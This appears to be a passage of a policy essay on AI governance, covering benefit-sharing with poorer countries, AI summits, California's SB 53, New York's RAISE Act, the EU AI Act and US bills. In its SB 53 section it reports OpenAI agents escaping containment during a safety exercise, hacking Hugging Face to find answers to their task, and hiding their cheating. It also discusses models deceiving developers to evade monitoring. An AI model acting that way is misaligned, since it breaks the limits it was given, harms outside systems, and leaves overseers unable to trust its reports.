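*B* is the yearly value of the benefits that only members get, *p* is how much the country's own membership lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe, *L* is the country's loss if that catastrophe happens, and *C* is the yearly cost of the limits.

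Suppose a middle-income country could afford a large training cluster. Dropping that project and admitting inspectors would cost it $400 million a year, and in return it would receive chips, model access and training worth $250 million a year. The whole agreement would also lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Since the catastrophe would cost this country $200 billion, the lower risk is worth $200 million a year to it. The gains total $450 million a year, so joining looks worthwhile.

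But the country gets most of that safety even if it stays out. If its own membership accounts for only a tenth of the reduction in risk, joining adds $20 million of safety rather than $200 million. Its total gains from joining then fall to $270 million, and it should refuse unless the others raise their offer to at least $380 million. If its government thinks there is only a 60% chance that the others will pay, they have to promise about $633 million.

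Other countries could afford to pay for this country's membership. If the catastrophe would cost them $50 trillion, the membership is worth $5 billion a year to them. Getting dozens of governments to share the bill is difficult, however, because each would prefer the others to pay.

Malawi, by contrast, has no frontier project to give up. It would lose almost nothing by accepting the limits, but its membership would barely reduce the risk, so donors who cared only about preventing catastrophe would have little reason to pay it. If payments were based on how much each country's membership reduced the risk, most of the money would go to countries that could build something dangerous, which are rarely the poorest. Such payments would also tempt governments to start frontier projects in order to be paid for stopping.

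### What happened to the nuclear bargain

The Elders want AI governance to draw on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Under the treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

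The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. But the nuclear powers kept their side of the bargain badly. The treaty set no deadline for disarmament, and the five nuclear powers that joined it still have their weapons. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent, so the countries without weapons could no longer threaten not to renew it, which had been their best source of leverage. Five years later the nuclear powers agreed to steps towards disarmament that included bringing a ban on nuclear tests into force, which still has not happened.

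Some countries got the benefits without the limits. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1974 it tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to sell it civilian technology anyway. North Korea was a member of the treaty when, in 1994, it obtained a promise of two reactors and regular fuel oil in return for freezing its weapons programme. The deal collapsed, nobody finished the reactors, and North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb.

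The IAEA's budget also favours inspections over technical help for poorer countries. Members fund inspections through compulsory dues, but technical help relies mostly on voluntary contributions. An AI agreement could easily repeat this arrangement by making safety limits binding while leaving benefit-sharing dependent on donations.

The comparison with the nuclear treaty is weakest on the source of the danger. Every new nuclear power adds to the risk of nuclear war, so a promise by Brazil or Egypt not to build nuclear weapons is valuable. With AI, most of the danger comes from the few countries that already train frontier models. Inspectors who visited every country except the United States and China would miss nearly all frontier training. An AI bargain would therefore have to limit the countries that provide the benefits as well as those that receive them, which the nuclear treaty largely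 failed to do.

### What the leaders could share

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, is the best-known proposal for sharing AI's profits. It proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Under its illustrative schedule, which works like income tax, a company would give away nothing from profits up to 0.1% of the world's total output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

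If world output is $120 trillion, a company with a profit of $150 billion would owe $0.3 billion, and one with a profit of $2.4 trillion would owe about $251 billion. The promise's main attraction is its low expected cost while profits that large look unlikely. A company that already expects them has much more reason to refuse.

A promise made so early is also easy to abandon, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a legally binding contract. OpenAI, for example, once capped its investors' returns and said that the excess would go to its nonprofit, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. Even with a contract, the money would arrive only after AI had made somebody enormously rich. A country that accepted limits in 2027 might wait decades for its share, much as countries without nuclear weapons are still waiting for disarmament. The clause also places no conditions on the people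 who receive the money, so it could fund a safety bargain but would not secure safety commitments by itself.

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Claire Dennis and colleagues divide the possibilities into sharing the resources needed to build AI, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the proceeds. The forms differ in how far they spread dangerous capability, and in whether the giver can stop:

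| What the leaders share | Does it spread dangerous capability? | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Only indirectly, through what the recipient buys | Only future payments |
| Access to a hosted model | Somewhat, though the provider can watch for misuse | Yes, at once |
| Skills | It depends: someone who can test a model's defences also knows how to attack them | No |
| Chips | Little in a small pool, much in a cluster large enough for frontier training | Not easily, once delivered |
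| Model weights | Yes, to anyone who obtains a copy | No |

Donors prefer benefits they can withdraw, because they can then punish a country that breaks the rules, but recipients worry that donors will withdraw them for some other reason, as with the US order against two Anthropic models in June 2026. Money is the safest benefit to give and lets the recipient choose how to spend it, but a country that can't get an export licence can't use it to buy advanced chips.

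Delivering chips in yearly instalments would be a reasonable compromise. If the deliveries stopped, a clinic could keep using the chips it had, so nobody could shut it down overnight. But chips become outdated within a few years, so the country receiving them would still have a reason to keep its safety commitments.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

Governments have put AI safety and sharing AI's benefits in the same documents since the first global summit on AI safety, which the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Digital Watch's *The Bletchley Declaration on AI safety*, 28 countries, including the United States and China, supported the resulting declaration. It was mostly about the dangers of frontier AI, but it offered poorer countries "development-oriented approaches" that "could help" them build AI capacity (quoted in Resilience Intel, 2023). It did not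 require anyone to fund these approaches or set conditions for receiving them.

Later summits shifted their focus towards AI's benefits. The Bletchley summit was called the AI Safety Summit, the Paris summit in February 2025 was the AI Action Summit, and the Delhi summit in February 2026 was the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that AI's power lay "in the hands of a few", according to Global Issues' *At AI Summit, diplomats and Pharrell mull destiny of tech revolution* (2025). The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement.

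The Delhi summit was the first of these held in the Global South. Guterres said there that a few wealthy countries or billionaires could not be left to decide AI's future (Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026)). The United States and China both endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration. People worried about catastrophe complained that the summit had sidelined safety, and some of the most direct discussion of frontier risks took place at a side event run by AI Safety Connect.

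Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises that event. Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, called for the leading labs to slow their race. Most of the officials on the panel had more modest concerns. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that small states can't dictate the rules for systems built elsewhere, but can turn scientific findings into policy and pay for testing. Her Malaysian counterpart, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect in a country without an agency to enforce them. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank wanted richer countries and companies to help poorer countries build in protection before they deploy AI widely. He mentioned exercises in which technology companies simulate attacks so that officials learn to defend their systems.

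These officials counted the capacity to manage AI's dangers among the benefits that poorer countries lacked. That makes the bargain easier, because a donor who wants fewer disasters and a government that wants more expertise can both support the same training programme. But the programme wouldn't give Malaysia any control over what American and Chinese labs build.

The UN then brought in countries that the earlier meetings had left out. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026, and the new scientific panel is to report to it every year. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called the two bodies "building blocks" of a new architecture (UN News, 2025). Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

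In his opening speech, which the UN published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres complained of an experiment on our societies "without a plan and without consent". Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired the discussion on safety, recalled in a session the UN transcribed the next day that he had also asked for common baselines for frontier systems. In September, Finlay (2026) wrote in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks already existed.

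The two UN bodies can give governments a shared account of the evidence and a place to negotiate, but they cannot inspect laboratories or buy chips for anyone. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the scientific panel with Yoshua Bengio, told UN News before the Geneva meeting that the open question was whether member states would act (Global Issues).

### The calls of September and November

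The Norwegian and Finnish leaders moved first. Their September call, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, makes a request to each of three groups:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
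- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Only the middle request gives poorer countries anything specific. They would get help evaluating AI systems, but no promise of chips, money or access to the models. The pledge not to widen the gap between countries comes before the requests and includes no mechanism for carrying it out.

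Kenya and South Africa were among the first signatories, along with Germany, Canada and Singapore, but no Latin American country was. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among those missing. The absences of the United States and China matter most, because the proposed institution would mainly have to verify what American and Chinese developers do. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement while the United Kingdom chaired the G20.

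That month Guterres warned at the UN that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026). The US government chose a voluntary approach. President Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to a code of conduct on AI safety (Grenada Chronicle, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight*, 2026). Brookings had already described the US and China as moving further apart (*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

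France, which had not joined the September call at its launch, produced its own text, the Paris Call for AI Security, in November. By 20 November, the Norway-Finland call had the support of 32 states and the European Commission, while the Paris Call had the support of 17 states and 10 AI developers, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Three days later, President Macron put the Paris figures at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

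Developers' signatures are valuable because developers can change how they test their models without waiting for a law, but they can also back out. To make that harder, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before they could sell in a country's market, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). In this exchange, the company makes the safety commitment and gets customers in return. This would work well for the EU, whose market few developers would give up, but a poor country that tried it alone might lose the product.

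### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026 to discuss the gap between AI's growing risks and many countries' ability to deal with them. Gill illustrated the gap with World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to incidents such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six.

The organisers left military AI off the agenda and planned no negotiated outcome. The United States was to send a senior diplomat, and the UN also expected Chinese experts. Neither country had to accept or refuse a text, which probably made attending easier but weakened the result.

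The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. On safety, participants asked for stronger institutions to manage AI's risks and support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips.

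The pools resemble the buying alliance that Fabro Steibel proposed. The pools' managers could check users' identities and report serious incidents in return for the chips, but the participants seem to have asked for the pools as a benefit, without these duties.

An interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether a frontier lab should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a lab's models in an emergency. Mottley said yes to both, and said the switch "has to be a condition of the sale".

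Liability would be hard to enforce, because a Barbadian court would struggle to collect from an American company with no property in Barbados. The island has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company that disliked the rule could leave without losing much business. A common Caribbean rule would be harder to ignore. According to Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), the region's heads of government have agreed to set up a commission on AI policy, which might be able to draft such a rule.

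The switch would protect Barbados from a product it had bought, such as an agent damaging a ministry's records. It wouldn't stop an attacker who used the same model from another country, or anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer. It also wouldn't help when an order from Washington cuts off a model, as one did in June. Small states need a right to stop a service and a guarantee that others won't stop it without notice. A government could also use its switch to silence critics, so a court should have to approve any cut-off that lasts more than a few days.

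Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply them. Gill had earlier described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation. Guterres asked member states to develop it within a year, but the call he announced at the end of the summit was only to "begin discussions". His term ends in December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for it.

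Guterres also promoted a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with a target of $3 billion, the successor to a fund that the UN's advisory body recommended in 2024. He told reporters that the General Assembly had proposed it, but Verum Signal found that he had proposed it to the Assembly himself. Member states have not voted to endorse the target, and the summit doesn't appear to have produced any funding pledges.

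A $3 billion fund would give about $25 million to each of the 118 countries that the advisory body found in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. At $2 per chip-hour, each country could rent around 1,450 H100s for one year. For Malawi, this would be a large gain that far exceeds the cost of any limits it would face. It wouldn't persuade the middle-income country in the earlier example, which needed $380 million every year. A fund of this size can therefore help countries that have little to give up, but it is too small to persuade countries that might otherwise build frontier models to hold back.

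### What poorer countries can offer

Mottley said that safety and inclusion can't be separated, because a country that can't understand or regulate AI systems can't protect its people (Xinhua's Chinese-language report). The UN's scientific panel supplied some evidence for this in a brief on capacity-building on the eve of the summit. The panel found that AI models perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, and recommended that countries test models in their own languages.

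Poorer countries can offer safety testing in their own languages in exchange for AI's benefits. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack in English but agrees in Haitian Creole, an attacker anywhere can use a translation program to exploit the weakness. A tester in Port-au-Prince who finds it therefore helps protect a bank in New York too. Developers could pay for this useful work instead of paying countries to give up frontier projects they never had.

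Companies also have commercial reasons to support sharing AI's benefits. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", and also that it needed to spread faster, especially in the global South. Microsoft sells AI, so it would profit from that faster spread. The new customers' safety would depend on whether the local testers and response teams were in place before the products arrived.

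### Whether safety and sharing depend on each other

None of the texts from Bletchley to Bridgetown seems to make sharing benefits and accepting safety commitments conditional on each other, so that one side may stop performing if the other does. A country can sign the Norway-Finland call and give nothing to poorer countries, and a poorer country could apparently receive money from the proposed fund without accepting an inspection. The last item in Guterres's framework, support for putting the safety measures into practice, comes closest, because it addresses the problem that a rule is useless to a government that can't afford to apply it. But it doesn't specify what happens if the support never comes.

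Governments made a stronger link between benefits and commitments in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1990 its members created a fund through which rich countries pay for poorer ones to switch to safer chemicals. Under the amended treaty, poorer countries' capacity to meet their obligations "will depend upon" that money and on the transfer of technology. The treaty also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries that have not joined. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion, and countries have phased out nearly all of the chemicals the treaty first covered.

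That success owed a lot to substitutes that the chemical companies could sell at a profit. A government that wants the strongest frontier AI model has no obvious safe substitute. But the fund's method of payment would work well for AI. The fund covered the extra cost of complying, so a poor country didn't lose by joining, and a country that polluted more couldn't demand whatever payment it wanted.

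Making benefits conditional on safety commitments would also have drawbacks. If a donor withheld testers and response teams from a country that refused inspections, the country's hospitals would be easier to attack and everyone would learn less about how models fail. Poorer governments might reasonably see the conditions as coercion, especially if they had no part in writing them. Basic safety help should therefore come without conditions. Conditions make more sense for large computing clusters and the strongest models, because those can do serious damage if misused.

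The larger bargain would require the United States and China to accept limits of their own, and neither has offered to. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. That is plausible, but a crisis would probably favour measures that can be agreed quickly, and governments can order a restriction much faster than they can set up a fund. If poorer countries want benefit-sharing to survive such a negotiation, they would do well to draft its terms beforehand. A regional chip pool would be a good place to start. Its members would receive chips each year in return for identity checks and incident reports, and would have the right to suspend the reports if the chips didn't arrive.

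## Laws and declarations that serve both agendas

Even without a global agreement, a country or a US state can regulate its own AI developers. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, argued that campaigners against present harms and people who fear extinction should pursue such laws together, because both groups wanted regulation and their feud was helping industry lobbyists. They listed six policies that each side could support for its own reasons: more AI expertise in government, better ways of measuring AI systems, independent audits, incident tracking, disclosure, and clear liability for harm.

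California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, combines duties to prevent catastrophe with a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

### Five measures that both sides want

Arnold and Toner's list included audits, incident reports and liability. Both sides also have reasons to want whistleblower protection and public compute, which were not on the list.

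| Measure | Equity reason | Catastrophe reason | Where they would split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | People whom software ranks can't inspect it themselves | Developers may miss or understate dangerous abilities | Which tests come first, and when |
| Incident reporting | Shows whom AI harms | Gives warning before a disaster | Whether a biased decision counts, or a near miss that hurt nobody |
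| Whistleblower protection | Workers can expose abuse without losing their jobs | Staff may be the only people who know about a failed safety test | Which workers, and which dangers |
| Liability | Victims get compensation | Developers have a reason to be careful | Who can sue, and what to do about damage too large to pay for |
| Public compute | Universities and small firms get chips | Safety researchers can work without depending on the labs | Whether managers limit what people train and run |

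A law that only gives evaluators early access to models would do much more for tests of pathogen risk than for tests of bias. Evaluators need to check before release whether a model would help someone create a pathogen. Testing for bias usually requires records from the hospital or employer that uses the model, which don't exist until the model is in use.

Incident reports raise a similar problem. People who track discrimination want many small harms listed publicly, so that victims can find each other. Those who fear catastrophe want near misses reported, and may accept keeping those reports secret because a detailed account of a break-in could help the next attacker.

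Advocates of fair distribution and people focused on catastrophic risk would both support whistleblower protection for an engineer who reports a hidden test result. Unions would also want it to cover contract workers who label violent text for low pay, even though these workers have nothing to report about extinction risk.

Liability works well for a job applicant who can sue over a biased rejection, but it works badly for the largest disasters. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful. Someone focused on catastrophe would therefore add compulsory insurance or penalties for taking the risk in the first place.

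The two sides disagree least about public compute while the cluster is small, because a thousand chips can't train a frontier model in a reasonable time. They would still have to decide whether the cluster's managers should check what users run.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first tried to combine these measures in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have required annual independent audits and a way to shut models down, protected whistleblowers and set up CalCompute. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. Many supporters of the equity agenda would agree, but his objection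 isn't a reason to leave the largest models unregulated.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 followed their report. An analysis written for the California Legislature calls the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". The bill also became weaker as it was redrafted. An earlier version required annual audits by independent third parties, according to a summary by the bill-tracking service LegiPlex, but the final law does not.

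### What SB 53 requires

The text of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
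- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, by a model without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Fifty people is a low threshold. Saeri and colleagues used a million deaths, 20,000 times as many, in their survey of experts. A biased program that steers sick patients away from care could easily injure more than 50 people, but the list of causes and the words "single incident" exclude it. They also exclude the slow accumulation of harms that Kasirzadeh describes.

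The definition has two important exceptions. It leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, so it wouldn't cover a lawful military use of AI, however dangerous. It also leaves out information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). This second exception is a test of marginal risk, and it sensibly excludes other foundation models from the baseline. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that an earlier open model gives the same one, and a series of small increases in risk can't all escape the definition that way.

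Developers with revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then comply with it. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but the company still decides what to promise. The company can also weaken its promise, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

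With each new frontier model, developers must publish a report that lists its intended uses and the languages it supports. The largest developers must also include a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to use any. The law also does not require tests in each language, although the UN's scientific panel found that models can be less safe in some languages.

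Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. This helps people who worry that a few executives might keep the strongest model for themselves, though only officials will see the summaries.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027.

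The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. If one of them shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest companies must provide an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates. Other employees who report lawbreaking keep their ordinary protection under California law, but the rules add no protection for workers such as data labellers.

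Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue. These provisions don't give injured people a new way to claim compensation.

A separate section of the law requires a fully owned public cloud called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California, that widens access to computing power. A consortium of 14 members would design it, including three representatives of labour organisations and three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. Unlike the safety duties, this section takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

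### Which real events would count

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are a theft of model weights and a loss of control, if either leads to death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring. This deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

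The program that underestimated how sick Black patients were wouldn't qualify, because it wasn't a frontier model and didn't deceive anyone. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 probably wouldn't either, because they caused no known injuries and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

An OpenAI case from the same month is harder. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. That could be deception of the fourth kind, but OpenAI could argue that it didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Sanders's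 office. The 15-day reporting period starts at discovery, so officials might have waited about a month for a report.

The definition therefore excludes the standard example of one agenda and may exclude the 2026 events that most alarmed supporters of the other. Legislators could fix much of this by requiring a report whenever a model enters someone else's system without permission. These reports would warn people who fear loss of control and help the customers of the company whose system was entered. However, the law's yearly review covers only the definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model", so the definition of an incident could easily stay the same.

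### How the two halves have fared

The safety half of SB 53 has funding. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) includes $2.2 million and eight posts for the Department of Justice to implement the law, $618,000 and two posts for the Office of Emergency Services, and $360,000 and one post for the Department of Technology. The Department of Justice's $2.2 million is about what the same budget spends on AI note-taking in prison health records. The eleven posts are a small staff to oversee the world's largest AI companies.

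In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this. The dispute was over how to read the framework, which shows a weakness of letting companies draft the rules they must follow. Outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported, since the first yearly totals aren't due until January.

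The equity half has barely begun. The June budget report lists nothing for CalCompute under the agency that is supposed to set up the consortium. UC CalCompute Coalition's *What the Consortium Does* explains that nobody can form the consortium until the legislature provides money. The consortium's report is still due on 1 January 2027. As of August, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in a register of required reports, showed no report.

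Volunteers at a non-profit also called CalCompute sought about $13,700 in donations to write the report themselves, mostly to rent computing power, with the rest for language models. A good report could help persuade legislators, but it wouldn't replace the consortium, in which labour organisations and consumer advocates have guaranteed seats.

California's community colleges want $21 million from the state next year for a more independent AI network, according to *Why some California colleges are creating their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026). At $2 an hour per chip, the full amount would rent about 1,200 H100s for a year. The University of California, CalCompute's intended home, is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal. In November it announced another deal to give its students ChatGPT.

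### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53, and they removed the ban. The final act is still stricter than the California law in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. The act takes effect in January 2027.

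The RAISE Act doesn't create a public computing cluster, but New York was already paying for one. In 2024 the state committed up to $275 million to Empire AI, a shared computing centre for its universities. That separate budget decision did more for public compute than California has done by including it in a safety law. People who want a measure that costs money may do better to seek an appropriation than to add it to a bill with another purpose.

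The EU's AI Act makes fairness and catastrophic risk part of the same duty. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also test them and report incidents, and the act defines that risk to include harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

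A serious incident can be a death, major damage or a disruption of critical infrastructure, but it can also be a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a frontier model inside a recruitment tool illegally rejected applicants because of their race, that could be reportable in Europe but would not be in California. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

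In practice the EU also puts catastrophe first. Its voluntary code of practice, which helps developers show that they comply with the act, names four risks they must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers have more discretion over whether to assess discrimination. The code gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report a breach of fundamental rights. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months for the act's separate rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, while the main duties for general-purpose models stayed in force.

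### The alliance against federal pre-emption

Campaigners agree most firmly that Congress should not override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

This agreement is substantive because a senator who accepts it knows how to vote, and each side has something to lose. If states lost their power to regulate AI, the unions would lose rules on hiring software and the safety groups would lose SB 53, which doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. Although its supporters don't want Congress to override California's law, SB 53 itself cancels any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

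A federal offer could divide the alliance between safety groups and unions. If Congress proposed to apply SB 53's duties nationwide, add independent audits, and block state laws on AI in hiring, safety groups would gain more than they did in California, but unions would lose most of what they had fought for. The Great American AI Act came close to such an offer by combining transparency duties for the largest developers with limits on the states. Encode still joined the unions' letter against limits of this kind, which is better evidence of a real alliance than a shared list of principles. The alliance would be harder to maintain if Congress offered safety groups more.

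### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026 has five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, preserving liberty, and holding companies accountable. One test of whether its principles express real agreement is whether an official could use them to decide a case.

The ban on developing superintelligence passes this test fairly well. A company that announced such a project now would violate the ban, because there is no scientific consensus that the project would be safe. The demand for off-switches on powerful systems also passes. "Broadly shared prosperity" doesn't, because it sets no tax, wage or ownership rule, so Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon can both sign it without agreeing on economic policy.

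The declaration's demands about catastrophe are therefore more specific than its demands about distribution. Its principle against AI monopolies falls between the two in specificity. It would clearly forbid one company from controlling the whole market, but it doesn't settle whether five large developers are too few, or whether breaking them up would make the race among developers more dangerous.

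### Two bills from Bernie Sanders

In March 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a law protecting working families, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity" from AI's dangers. Unlike most of the texts here, the bill would require Congress to meet both agendas' demands before construction could resume.

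But the bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to any country without laws that protect workers and guard against AI's existential risks, which would be hard on poorer countries. Malawi, for example, could lose access to chips because it had no law on existential risks from AI, even though it has no means of creating those risks.

Sanders's second bill, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written with Representative Greg Casar, is mostly about catastrophic risk. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders attacked "Big Tech oligarchs" when he announced the bill, but its official summary includes no compensation, job protection or wider access to AI. The agency's advisory board would consist of AI experts, whereas CalCompute's consortium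 reserves three of its 14 seats for labour.

The definition of superintelligence is also very broad, covering any system that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in a November headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. This is plausible, since frontier models already match skilled people at many tasks. That month Casar called for a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

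The two agendas do agree here, but on one agenda's terms, because politicians known for their work on inequality have adopted the strictest demand of people who fear extinction. A ban could serve equity indirectly by stopping the leading companies from gaining the power that superintelligence might bring, but it would not help people whom existing software has already harmed. Axios also notes that Sanders and Bannon are united in opposing data centres. This shows how widely hostility to AI companies is shared, but not that the people who share it agree on what should replace those companies.

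### The statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They included the physicist Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for a pause, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long doubted that AI threatens human survival. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

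The signatories agreed on a judgement about one company, but they almost certainly disagree about the remedy. Tegmark would presumably want Anthropic to slow down, while an accelerationist might only want it to stop asking others to slow down. The statement could affect investors, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, but it contains no policy for legislators to adopt. Its main charge concerns safety and consistency, so it would apply equally to a company that shared its profits generously.

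### The case that the agreement is only verbal

A critic can argue from SB 53 alone that safety groups gained much more than equity groups. The law says CalCompute should advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but gives it no money. It also limits reportable incidents to a few extreme kinds and offers victims no compensation. Someone focused on catastrophe could be nearly as disappointed, because the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and the audits were both dropped before the law passed. Anthropic endorsed the bill, which suggests that at least one large developer found it acceptable.

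The history also counts against Arnold and Toner's belief that a united front would bring influence. Economic Security California Action, an economic justice group, sponsored SB 1047 in 2024 with Encode and the Center for AI Safety's political arm. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, it also sponsored SB 53, with Encode and the Secure AI Project. SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed, although similar alliances backed both. The biggest change was that SB 53 required much less.

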